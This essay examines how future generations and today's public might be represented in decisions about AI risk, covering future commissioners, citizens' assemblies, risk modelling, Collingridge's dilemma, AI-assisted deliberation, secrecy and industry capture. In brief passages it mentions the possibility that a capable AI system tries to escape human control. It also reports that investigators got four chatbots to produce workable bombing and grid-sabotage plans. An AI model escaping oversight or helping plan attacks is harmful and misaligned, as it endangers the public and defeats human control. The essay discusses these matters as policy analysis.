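*Enfranchising the future* (Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey) identifies two kinds of argument for giving future people representatives. One appeals to justice, on the grounds that the living owe something to their successors and a representative may help ensure that they provide it. The other appeals to legitimacy, on the grounds that a decision is defective if the people it affects had no voice in it. If a parliament adopted, without any prompting, exactly the climate policy that an ideal representative of the future would have wanted, it would satisfy the justice argument but not the legitimacy argument, because future people would still have had no voice in the decision.

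*Future generations in democracy* (2015) opposes special representation for future generations. It argues that supporters of special representation overlook its drawbacks, which include unequal political power among the living and distorted debate, and that what matters is impartial deliberation that takes everyone's interests into account.

The argument is right about the costs, but it relies on the living to be impartial, and negligence is precisely a failure of that.

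The political philosopher Anja Karnein worries instead that politicians may find it convenient to present their own agendas as those of future people, who cannot contradict them. Karnein also doubts that appealing to future people's autonomy solves the problem, because respecting people's autonomy usually means deferring to the preferences they have, and nobody knows what those will be. Later generations will also disagree among themselves, as the living do.

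In her chapter of *Institutions for Future Generations*, edited by González-Ricoy and Gosseries (2016), Karnein nevertheless concluded that representation is possible. According to a review of the same title by Rutsche (2017), she favours a modified form of surrogate representation. In the ordinary form, a representative stands in for people who did not choose her but who share her constituents' interests.

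Some theorists think it is enough if the relevant audience accepts the representative. In 1993, for example, the Philippine Supreme Court let a group of children sue over logging licences on behalf of their own generation and later ones. Karnein thinks the audience must follow norms it already shares when it accepts a representative. *Justifying Representation of Future Generations and Nature* (Lawrence, 2022) describes her example of the World Trade Organization, whose members might accept whoever controls a country's army as that country's representative, but not the manager of a convenience store near the UN headquarters. A court can similarly check whether a campaign group has a record of defending long-term interests, but it can't ask future generations whether they are satisfied with how the group represents them.

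### Seats, delays and trustees

In 1996 the political theorist Andrew Dobson proposed reserving some seats in parliament for representatives of future generations, whom members of environmental groups would elect. These voters would care about posterity and could punish a representative who neglected it. Ekeli (2016), in *Electoral Design, Sub-Majority Rules, and Representation for Future Generations*, objects that members of environmental groups would have two votes each while everyone else had one, though Dobson was willing to take away their ordinary vote. Other people also care about the future, and environmentalists have no special knowledge of public debt or pensions. If the special representatives held 5% or 10% of the seats, a short-sighted majority could usually outvote them.

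Kristian Skagen Ekeli had earlier suggested giving every citizen a second vote for the reserved seats. That restores equality, but Thompson points out that the government would then have to decide which candidates were genuinely devoted to the future, which is a dangerous power.

Ekeli's later proposal drops the special seats and would let any third of the ordinary legislators delay a bill until after the next election, or demand a referendum one or two years later, if they made a reasonable case that the bill could seriously harm posterity. Their opponents would then have to rebut the case, and a constitutional court would settle disputes. This seems better because voters can remove everyone involved. But the opposition holds a third of the seats in most parliaments, so it would often be tempted to delay bills it disliked, and a court would have to judge its motives and its forecasts. The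 rule can also only hold up new laws, so it would not help if the danger came from a private company and parliament had done nothing.

Thompson thinks representatives should claim less, with the living acting as trustees of the democratic process rather than of future people's whole welfare. Nobody knows whether people in 2300 will want national parks, but they will need some way to decide such things together. Under the modest version of the principle, each generation should leave its successors at least as much control over their own affairs as it has over its own. Under a more demanding version, it should give them as much control as possible without reducing its own.

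Thompson models his trustees for future citizens on the Roman tribune, an official who stood outside ordinary politics and could intervene on behalf of the common people. The trustees could be an expert commission or a citizens' assembly. He thinks an assembly would have more legitimacy, because its members would at least resemble future ordinary citizens more than experts would. The trustees might suspend a law that would weaken future democracy until a court had reviewed it, or make governments publish a "posterity impact statement" justifying the damage. He calls these powers speculative.

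His evidence that citizens can do this kind of work comes from the Canadian province of British Columbia, which in 2004 asked 160 residents, chosen largely at random, to spend most of a year studying its electoral system. By most accounts they became competent and looked beyond local interests. Their proposal won almost 58% of the vote in a referendum but needed 60%. The case shows that citizens can take a long view of a subject that affects them too, but not that they would accept a large sacrifice for strangers.

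Trusteeship requires fewer guesses about the future than the other proposals, and it gives a clear answer in some extreme cases. Permanent rule by a superintelligence or a dictator, for example, would take away later people's control over their own affairs, whatever else they valued. Trusteeship offers much less guidance on how large a risk of such an outcome the living may take in return for benefits, which is where the modellers and their critics disagree most.

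The collection that includes Karnein's chapter has many other proposals. Michael MacKenzie would add a legislative chamber of randomly selected citizens, and Claudio López-Guerra would make politicians use certain public services exclusively, during and after their time in office, so that they lived with the results of their decisions. Rutsche complains that the book offers little on how to implement such ideas. The complaint is fair, because the people who would have to adopt these reforms would lose power.

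### Speaking as someone from the future

Researchers in Japan have asked living people to play the part of future ones, in a programme called Future Design. *Negotiating with the future* (Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues, 2016) tested the idea with a laboratory game. Groups of three played one after another, each representing a generation. Each group chose between a larger sum, initially about $36, and a smaller one, initially about $27, to share among its members. Taking the larger sum reduced both amounts by about $9 for the next group, while taking the smaller sum left them unchanged.

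If five groups in a row take the larger sum, they receive $36, $27, $18, $9 and nothing, a total of $90. If all five take the smaller sum, each receives $27, for a total of $135. Only the first group receives more when every group takes the larger sum.

In some groups, the researchers told one of the three members to negotiate on behalf of future generations. About 60% of those groups chose the sustainable option over the money, compared with 28% of the others. That is a large difference for a simple instruction. Part of it may exist because one member in three had already been told which side to take, and because members could guess from the instruction what the researchers hoped to see.

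The game also left out what makes real future people hard to represent. The next group wanted money, like the current one. Everyone knew what each choice would cost the next group, and its members would take part whatever the current group decided. The result is evidence that an advocate can reduce negligence, but it can't show whether advocates represent future people accurately, because everyone in the game already knew the next group's interests.

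A trial in Yahaba, a small town in northern Japan, was closer to real politics. Residents planned for the year 2060, and half of them took the role of people living then. This group imagined having travelled forward in time without ageing, and wore special clothes to help them stay in character. They then had to reach agreement with the residents who spoke for the present. Setälä reports that the exercise changed participants' policy priorities and brought out conflicts between generations that might otherwise have stayed hidden.

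Having participants in costume speak as residents of 2060 gives those representing the present someone to answer to, which is probably as near to accountability as anyone can get. But the role-players still live in today's Yahaba and have today's ideas about what makes a good town. When two of them disagree about what people in 2060 will want, neither can find out who is right. Residents of 2500 would be much harder to speak for than those of 2060, when some of the participants and most of their children could still be alive.

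Setälä would put the role-players inside a larger and more varied assembly, whose other members could challenge implausible claims about the future. She also thinks discussion has limits, because members who share an interest in the present may reinforce each other's bias, and a claim on behalf of the unborn is unlikely to carry much weight if it goes against what most members want. Inviting teenagers may evoke sympathy for later generations, but young people do not necessarily think further ahead than adults.

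### Offices for the future

Several governments have tried appointing an official instead. Israel's parliament had a commissioner for future generations, with the power to delay policy, from 2001 to 2006, but abolished the post after a single parliamentary term. The official reason was doubt about whether the commissioner could legitimately represent the future, but Setälä suspects that the commissioner had offended powerful present interests. Hungary gave a commissioner independent status in 2008, but made the post subordinate to the general ombudsman from 2012.

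The Welsh commissioner has lasted longer, perhaps because the post has less power. A 2015 law requires public bodies in Wales to consider the long term. The commissioner can advise them, review their work and make recommendations, but cannot overrule them. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a new stretch of motorway near Newport, which the Welsh government dropped in 2019. Derek Walker succeeded her in 2023. Lawrence cites research suggesting that Welsh institutions still have considerable work to do to make long-term thinking routine.

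So the officials with stronger powers lost them, while a weaker official survived. Three cases can't establish a rule, but we would expect this pattern if living people tolerate an advocate for future generations only while doing so requires little sacrifice from them.

United Nations member states repeatedly blocked proposals for a guardian of future generations. In September 2024 they adopted a Declaration on Future Generations, in which they promised to take the interests of future people into account, but it isn't legally binding. They took note of a proposal for a special envoy but didn't create the post. The General Assembly plans to review progress in the session that opens in September 2028. The European Commission has appointed a commissioner for intergenerational fairness, who is also responsible for youth, culture and sport.

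The philosophers Tyler John and William MacAskill have gone further and proposed a permanent citizens' assembly whose only task would be to represent the interests of future people. No national government appears to have created one. Longtermists have also suggested tying the members' pensions to the verdict of a later assembly. Members serving in 2060 might judge those who served in 2030, and expect to be judged themselves in 2090. This is a clever substitute for an election, and it might work for public debt or pollution. But it would not deter a mistake that caused extinction, because no later assembly would exist to cut the members' pensions.

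### Counting people who cannot speak

In an expected-value model, the modeller estimates how many people will live and how well, and adds their welfare to the total, so nobody has to stand in for future people. Their interests count even if nobody mentions them or the majority finds them inconvenient.

A democracy could never give every life equal weight, as a modeller can, and still be government by the people who have to obey the laws. Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate, 10¹⁴ future lives, is about 12,000 for every person now alive. If a parliament gave out seats in proportion, everyone now living would share one seat in 12,000. Any smaller share for the future is arbitrary, as Thompson says of the two seats that such proposals usually suggest.

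The modeller still has to decide what makes those lives go well and how to combine the well-being of different people. Suppose one policy leads to 10 billion future people with a well-being of 10 each, and another leads to a trillion people with a well-being of 0.2 each. The totals are 100 billion and 200 billion. A modeller who cares about the average prefers the first policy, while one who cares about the total prefers the second, in which every life is barely worth living. Thompson counts adding up well-being against utilitarianism, since it can make a larger population preferable even when everyone is much worse off.

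Asking future people wouldn't settle this, even if we could. The two policies would produce different populations, and each might be glad that its policy was chosen. Somebody alive now has to make the judgement. People alive now also have to decide whether a permanent failure to reach technological maturity counts as an existential catastrophe, as Bostrom says it does.

Center for Reducing Suffering's *Representing future generations in the political process* suggests deferring partly to future people's values, as a kind of cooperation across time. Each generation would give some weight to what its successors want, and they would do the same for it. This is attractive as an attitude, but a modeller can't put unknown values into a calculation. In practice, deferring to future people would mostly mean avoiding decisions they couldn't reverse, which is close to what Thompson recommends.

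Both methods involve speaking for future people, but they tend to go wrong in different ways. A model that counts every life helps prevent neglect of future people, provided that the modeller doesn't discount the future heavily. It does little to prevent misrepresentation of them, because it can apply one person's idea of a good life to trillions of imagined lives. A varied assembly is better placed to notice that the idea is narrow, but more likely to forget the future when its members have something to lose.

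Deliberation and modelling can therefore check each other to some extent. A modeller could show an assembly two break-even chances of catastrophe, one that counts only people alive today and one that also counts later generations. The members could then ask what assumptions about how those generations would live went into the second.

Future people's interests are easier to guess for a decision about delaying AI than for most policies. Someone born in 2200 would hardly notice whether a cure arrived in 2030 or 2031, but would care a great deal about whether humanity had survived. An honest advocate for that person would accept a long delay for a small reduction in risk. The delay would harm people who are ill now, but they can take part in the deliberation themselves.

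## Speed, secrecy and capture

People alive today can speak for themselves, but only if someone asks them in time, shows them the evidence and acts on what they say. Critics of participation argue that AI moves too fast for assemblies, that companies and governments keep the important facts secret, and that the companies will end up controlling any public process meant to check them. Risk modellers work under the same conditions, so these objections may count against expert modelling too.

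### Can an assembly keep up?

In 2026 the leading AI companies released new frontier models every few months. An assembly may need to meet for only a few days, but organisers first have to recruit members and prepare the evidence, and a government has to respond afterwards. Snohomish County's assembly met in the spring and presented its report in July, and the county council then had to decide what to accept. If a similar process took six months from the first invitations to the final vote, and a company released a model every two months, the company would have released three more models by the time the members voted on one.

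Some public consultations take far longer. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how patients, experts and campaigners helped to redesign the US rules for allocating donated kidneys. Doctors and patient groups praised the new rules, which weigh ten factors, but the process took 20 years.

Instead of judging each model, an assembly can set a limit on risk or decide in advance what officials may do in an emergency, and such rules can stay in force through many releases. A government can also pause the work to give people time to deliberate. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some genetic-engineering experiments in the city and asked a board of residents, none of whom did such research, to consider the danger. After about four months, the board recommended letting the work go ahead with extra safeguards,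 and the council agreed. The case is encouraging because the accident people feared, the escape of a dangerous new organism, had never happened, just as an AI catastrophe hasn't. But unlike the council, which had authority over every laboratory it was worried about, no government has authority over all the companies in the AI race.

Experts are not always quicker. In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, Kornbluh (2026) describes a plan by Senator Mark Kelly to give federal agencies six months to define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. SaferAI's experts can spend up to a month on a single risk model. Jackson and colleagues report that participants in the September workshop on risk modelling generally thought modellers should update their work whenever the evidence changes substantially, for example when a much more capable AI model comes out. At the pace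 of 2026, that could mean several updates a year. Modellers can at least put new test scores into an existing risk model within hours, but they have to rebuild part of it if it left out something an AI system can do.

Kornbluh, who campaigns for stronger regulation, wants the law to include default rules that take effect when an agency misses a deadline. An assembly could use a default rule too. If a company couldn't release a certain kind of model until the assembly had reported, the company would have a reason to cooperate. Opponents of the release would have a reason to stall, so the assembly would need a deadline.

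### Collingridge's dilemma

A faster assembly may also have to decide with less knowledge. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described this problem as a dilemma of control. When a technology is young, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they do know, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

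Collingridge used the car as his example, as *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were built and used, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Today the pollution is well known, but so much else depends on cars that change is slow and expensive. Collingridge called this dependence entrenchment.

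AI may face both halves of the dilemma at once. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, so it is already hard to remove, yet nobody knows whether a much more capable system would try to escape human control. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, points out that a technology's effects usually become clear only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into social and economic life. If that is true of AI, waiting for better evidence about loss of control means letting AI become more entrenched.

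Collingridge's remedy was to prefer corrigible decisions, in which people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. He thought projects with long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure were usually hard to correct, a description that fits the largest AI data centres. His rule also favours keeping a model on a company's own computers over publishing its weights, because the company can withdraw a model it hosts but can't recover copies other people have made. The rule applies most strongly to decisions that risk extinction, which nobody could correct. According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge thought society should avoid any decision it cannot take in small steps.

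Collingridge also believed that early ignorance makes it impossible to maximise expected gains. Croy, a philosopher, replied that corrigibility costs money, and that nobody can decide how much of it to buy without some prediction of how serious the mistakes will be. Suppose hosting a model instead of publishing its weights gives up 5 units of benefit, and being able to withdraw the model would save 500 units if it proved dangerous. Hosting is then worthwhile only if the chance of danger is above 1%, and finding that threshold takes an expected-value calculation. Croy is right about this, but the estimate can be rough. A company that puts the chance between 3% and 30% can decide without narrowing the range, because all of it is above 1%.

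Collingridge wanted debate about a technology to continue for as long as people use it, and he wanted competing interest groups to share power, each with a veto. The need for continuing debate is a good argument for a standing assembly, which could revise its rules as evidence arrives. Giving every group a veto would be much harder to make work when a new model comes out every two months.

### Landemore's plan in three stages

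In August 2026 Landemore proposed starting with something quick and correcting it later. She would prefer careful, in-person deliberation from the start but doubts there is time.

| Stage | How people take part | What it produces | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot consultation | They answer questions that AI systems such as ChatGPT put to them | A short statement of what people want AI to do, and never do | Months |
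| Online deliberation | They talk to one another in real time, with AI facilitators | A fuller text, with reasons that people have checked | Longer, but still fairly quick |
| Assemblies | They join local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, and then a global one | A decision to approve, amend or replace the earlier texts | Several years |

The consultation would use the companies' chatbots because no government or broadcaster has regular two-way contact with so many people. Organisers could publish the answers by region, so that a global average wouldn't hide a disagreement between, say, Europeans who stress privacy and Africans who stress development.

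A billion users are only about one in eight people, and not a representative sample, so Landemore accepts that the text would have limited legitimacy. She answers that most early democratic constitutions excluded women and that later generations corrected this. The comparison is less comforting than she suggests, because women often waited more than a century for that correction, while companies might act on an AI constitution within months.

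The summaries would also reflect the values of the AI systems that wrote them. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist, which compared 25 leading models with survey answers from 88 countries and found some of the models more secular or more individualist than any society in the survey. The public also could not see how a model had turned millions of answers into a draft. Having several models debate one another would leave a record of the positions they had dropped, but a handful of companies would still control all the models.

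Even the consultation would take months, about as long as an ordinary assembly, and it would produce general principles. These might rule out some uses of AI, but a company couldn't use them to judge whether its monitoring was good enough for a particular release. The consultation would be more useful as preparation for an assembly, which could then spend its time on known disagreements between people in different regions.

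### Does AI help people deliberate?

The best-known evidence comes from the Habermas Machine, a system that researchers at Google DeepMind built to help groups find common ground and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts a set of possible group statements, for instance 32. Another predicts how each member would rank them, and the system treats these predicted rankings as votes to choose a winner. The members then criticise the winning statement and the system revises it. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

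*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports 5,734 participants, all in the United Kingdom. Slightly more than 56% preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). Tessler and colleagues, some of whom built the system, add that it took seconds where the human mediators took several minutes, and that the groups were less divided afterwards. The system gave minority opinions proportionate weight at first, and more after the critiques. These are good results for small groups discussing ordinary political questions. But 56% is a modest majority, and a group can agree on a false statement about AI risk.

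AI may also help people prepare for group discussion. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) reports an experiment in which some participants used AI to reflect on their views before meeting. Discussion brought the most extreme members of a group closer together in every version of the experiment, but most in the groups that had prepared with AI. Opinions moved in about the same overall direction in all the groups, which is some evidence that the AI didn't push people towards a particular view.

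Regulators do not always need agreement, though. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe, who argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with Habermas's theory, since Habermas did not think deliberation should be structured to produce consensus. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, also warns that an automatic summary might leave out rare opinions, and imagines 10,000 comments on a transport plan, of which 200 concern one immigrant neighbourhood. On the risk of AI catastrophe, the most valuable comment might come from a single laboratory employee who knows that nobody reads the monitoring alerts at night.

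*Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI speeds up the mediator, but participants still have to read, write and return as the discussion develops, which limits the time saved. AI representatives could reduce this burden by deliberating on people's behalf, but then people would no longer weigh the arguments themselves. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues for using AI only as support, so that participants still exchange the arguments and decide the conclusions.

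*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* also describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. This is a serious problem for Landemore's consultation, because the people most worried about AI might be the least likely to answer a chatbot's questions about it.

Risk modellers face a similar difficulty when they use language models as simulated experts. Jackson and colleagues warn that officials may distrust the models' estimates, even when those estimates are as accurate as human ones, because human experts have an institutional standing that software lacks.

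### What is secret, and from whom?

Some of what the public doesn't know about AI is unknown even to the people who build it. Nobody fully understands how the most capable models work. According to Kornbluh, Anthropic warned investors that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify". A security clearance wouldn't solve this problem for a citizen, and a professional modeller is hardly better off, so both have to rely on tests of what the models do.

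Trade secrets are different, because the company has the information and chooses not to share it. It may have good commercial reasons, but a law can still require it to let inspectors in. Independent evaluators with an employee's access could read the monitoring logs and tell an assembly whether staff respond to alerts, without publishing any code. In aviation, companies hesitated to share safety data directly with regulators, so NASA runs a confidential reporting system. Participants in the workshop on risk modelling wanted a similarly neutral body for AI.

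A third kind of information could help an attacker. Kornbluh describes a November report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress. The office's investigators posed as attackers and used four leading chatbots to plan a bombing and sabotage of the power grid. Each plan was workable and took less than half a day. An assembly ought to know that this happened, how hard it was and whether the companies have fixed it, but it doesn't need to see the plans.

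Courts have long asked ordinary people to judge cases that involve secrets. In the United States, the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 lets a judge approve an unclassified summary in place of secret evidence, so that jurors can reach a verdict without reading the original. Federal grand juries of 16 to 23 citizens hear evidence in private, decide whether to bring charges, and must keep what they hear secret. The Swiss residents who took part in the safety evaluation of a nuclear-waste site did more technical work than most jurors do.

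A jury for AI might have 12 vetted members who examine the sensitive details and advise a larger assembly, which sees a summary. Keeping the jury small would help prevent leaks. If each member independently has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 11% with 12 members and 63% with 100. But 12 people can't reflect the diversity of a country, and vetting would make this worse. A security service might reject anyone with a criminal record or family abroad, and a government could use the vetting to keep out its critics.

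Dangerous information is less of an obstacle for modellers, because a company or government can give a few specialists security clearance and show them everything. Some workshop participants suggested that the structure of a risk model is often more useful to share than its exact figures, which may be more sensitive. Citizens who saw only the structure could notice a missing step, but not that a probability was ten times too low.

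Secrecy still weakens a risk model, because it leaves fewer people to find its mistakes. It may also fail to achieve its purpose. Cremer and Kemp doubt that the extraordinary secrecy around American nuclear weapons did much to stop their spread, although it did reduce democratic control over the military.

### Participation-washing

A quick, open process can still make no difference. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) had seen organisations in international development, architecture and business invite people to take part in ways that exploited them or legitimised an unfair plan. Their paper, *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, calls this "participation-washing".

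Sloane and colleagues distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People take part as workers when their clicks, photographs and corrections help train a system, usually without pay and sometimes without their knowledge. In a consultation, designers invite people to a short project, such as a workshop, but make no lasting commitment to them. Participation as justice requires a long partnership that benefits both sides, and Sloane and colleagues doubt that companies can do it well. They also warn that consultation can become a performance. If a city requires workshops before approving a building, the experts may hold them and then ignore what residents ask for.

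By this standard, nearly all the public exercises on AI so far count as consultation. Landemore's chatbot survey might also become unpaid work if the companies used people's answers to improve their products.

*Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) gives an older example of the same abuse. In the 1920s, British colonial officials in Africa governed through local chiefs, which gave foreign rule an appearance of local participation. Birhane and colleagues also draw on Sherry Arnstein, who in 1969 described participation without a redistribution of power as "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless". Arnstein pictured participation as a ladder whose rungs represent how much power citizens gain (*Participation in the age of foundation models*, 2024).

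Birhane and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google or its AI laboratory DeepMind and so were criticising their own industry, conclude that exercises run by private organisations "cannot stand in for democratic politics". Citizens in a democracy have a right to hold decision-makers to account, which participants in a company's forum lack because they are there only by invitation. This is a strong reason not to let a company's forum settle how much risk the public should bear. The argument has less force against an assembly that a parliament convenes and promises to respond to.

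A sponsor can protect its plans by choosing a question that doesn't affect them. In 2022 Meta brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying in virtual reality. Bullying is a real problem, but no answer could have stopped Meta from building a more powerful AI model. A sponsor can also let a promising exercise lapse. In 2023 OpenAI selected 10 teams from nearly 1,000 applicants to test ways of gathering public input on AI. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it fell far short of what the company's reach could support.

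Sponsors who want people to trust the result can let critics help write the question and promise in advance to publish a reply to every recommendation. Weinberg suggests that independent auditors help trace how later decisions used or discarded what citizens said. This wouldn't force a company to follow the advice, but it would make ignoring it more embarrassing.

### Who pays for the risk models?

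Expert analysis has been open to capture for at least as long. Genus and Stirling recall the case of Robert Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Kehoe was also medical director of the company that sold the lead additive for petrol. Collingridge cited the case as an example of how a few experts can dominate a field. He warned separately that some interests can afford far more expertise than others.

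A few wealthy donors have paid for much of the research on existential risk. Cremer and Kemp added up the grants of Open Philanthropy, a foundation started by Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. By December 2021 it had given $196 million for risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and $37 million for global catastrophic risks. About three-fifths of the total went to AI, though not all of the money was for existential risks. Open Philanthropy had also given more than $14 million to the Oxford institute where Cremer worked, and it employed Carlsmith when he wrote his six-step model. Elon Musk had given $10 million to start the Future of Life Institute.

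Donors who worry about AI probably prefer researchers who share the worry, and such researchers are likely to publish higher risk estimates than other scholars would, though these figures don't show that anyone bought a conclusion. An AI company assessing its own product has an incentive to produce lower ones. The two biases won't necessarily cancel out, because a government may read the donors' research when it sets its priorities, while a company relies on its own assessment when it releases a model. The interests of donors and companies can also overlap, as when Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and gained a seat on its board.

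Companies also influence the wider debate. In 2024 Kevin Wei and colleagues published interviews with 17 experts on AI policy. Fifteen said that companies shape policy by setting the agenda, 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, and 10 mentioned influence over academic research. These figures reflect expert opinion and don't measure how much any law changed. Still, the history of risk thresholds is consistent with the emphasis on agenda-setting, since companies wrote their own thresholds before regulators had any.

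The American government is poorly equipped to check the companies' work. Kornbluh reports that its AI testing centre has a budget of about $10 million a year, while the Food and Drug Administration spends $2.1 billion overseeing drugs. A centre that small would probably have to rely on the companies it tests for much of its evidence.

Capture can also be harder to notice in a risk model than in an assembly. A company that wants a lower total needs only one expert to change one probability from 20% to 2%, which cuts the total tenfold and leaves the report looking as rigorous as before. Even a large international panel may be biased. Participants in the workshop noted that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change works by consensus, which has exposed it to pressure from governments, and that its reports have tended to understate the pace of climate change. Jackson and colleagues expect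 a similar panel on AI to face the same kinds of pressure.

Kornbluh describes several remedies that members of Congress have proposed or that existing laws use. The government could assign testers to companies, so that no company chooses its own. An expert agency could have its own source of funding. Citizens could sue to enforce safety rules, as some American environmental laws allow. A lawsuit lets citizens participate without a sponsor or an invitation, though the collider cases show how hard it can be for a judge to assess a disputed risk of catastrophe. Citizens would be more likely to win if the law set a specific duty, such as keeping a working off switch, because a court could then check for the switch without having to estimate the chance of disaster.

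### Does choosing members by lot prevent capture?

Supporters of assemblies often argue that choosing members by lottery protects an assembly from capture. The lottery does protect the choice of members, since nobody knows in advance whom to court. Members also don't need campaign donations or have a seat to defend. Experts on AI, however, are a much smaller group, and many of them have worked for an AI company or may want to.

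But the lottery can choose only from people who volunteer. Only about 2.5% of the people invited to the Swiss assembly were willing and available. Suppose that another assembly invited 7,000 people, that 1% of them belonged to an organised campaign for faster AI development, and that half of those campaigners volunteered. If everyone else volunteered at the Swiss rate, the pool would contain 35 campaigners and about 173 others, so the campaign would make up about 17% of it. An organised campaign against AI could do the same. Organisers can correct for this only if they ask about people's views and affiliations before they draw the names.

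Members can also come under pressure after the draw. Courts limit this danger by keeping most trials short and making jury tampering a crime. An assembly that sits for months while a company waits to release a valuable product would need similar protection.

More importantly, drawing the members by lot doesn't prevent a sponsor from choosing the question, the expert witnesses and the facilitators, or from ignoring the recommendations. A sponsor who can do all of this has little need to influence the members. If a company asks how to release a model safely and invites no expert who opposes the release, even a perfectly representative assembly is likely to answer that question rather than ask whether the model should be released.

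Organisers could extend the lottery to some of these choices, for instance by drawing witnesses from lists that the companies and their critics supply. The German-speaking region of Belgium has gone further, with a permanent council of 24 citizens that chooses the questions for new assemblies. The regional parliament has to debate the assemblies' recommendations and explain any refusal. In most exercises on AI, the sponsor has controlled the agenda. But the Belgian region has only about 80,000 people, and its parliament chose to create the council. A government racing to build AI would have much more to lose by letting citizens ask whether the race should continue.
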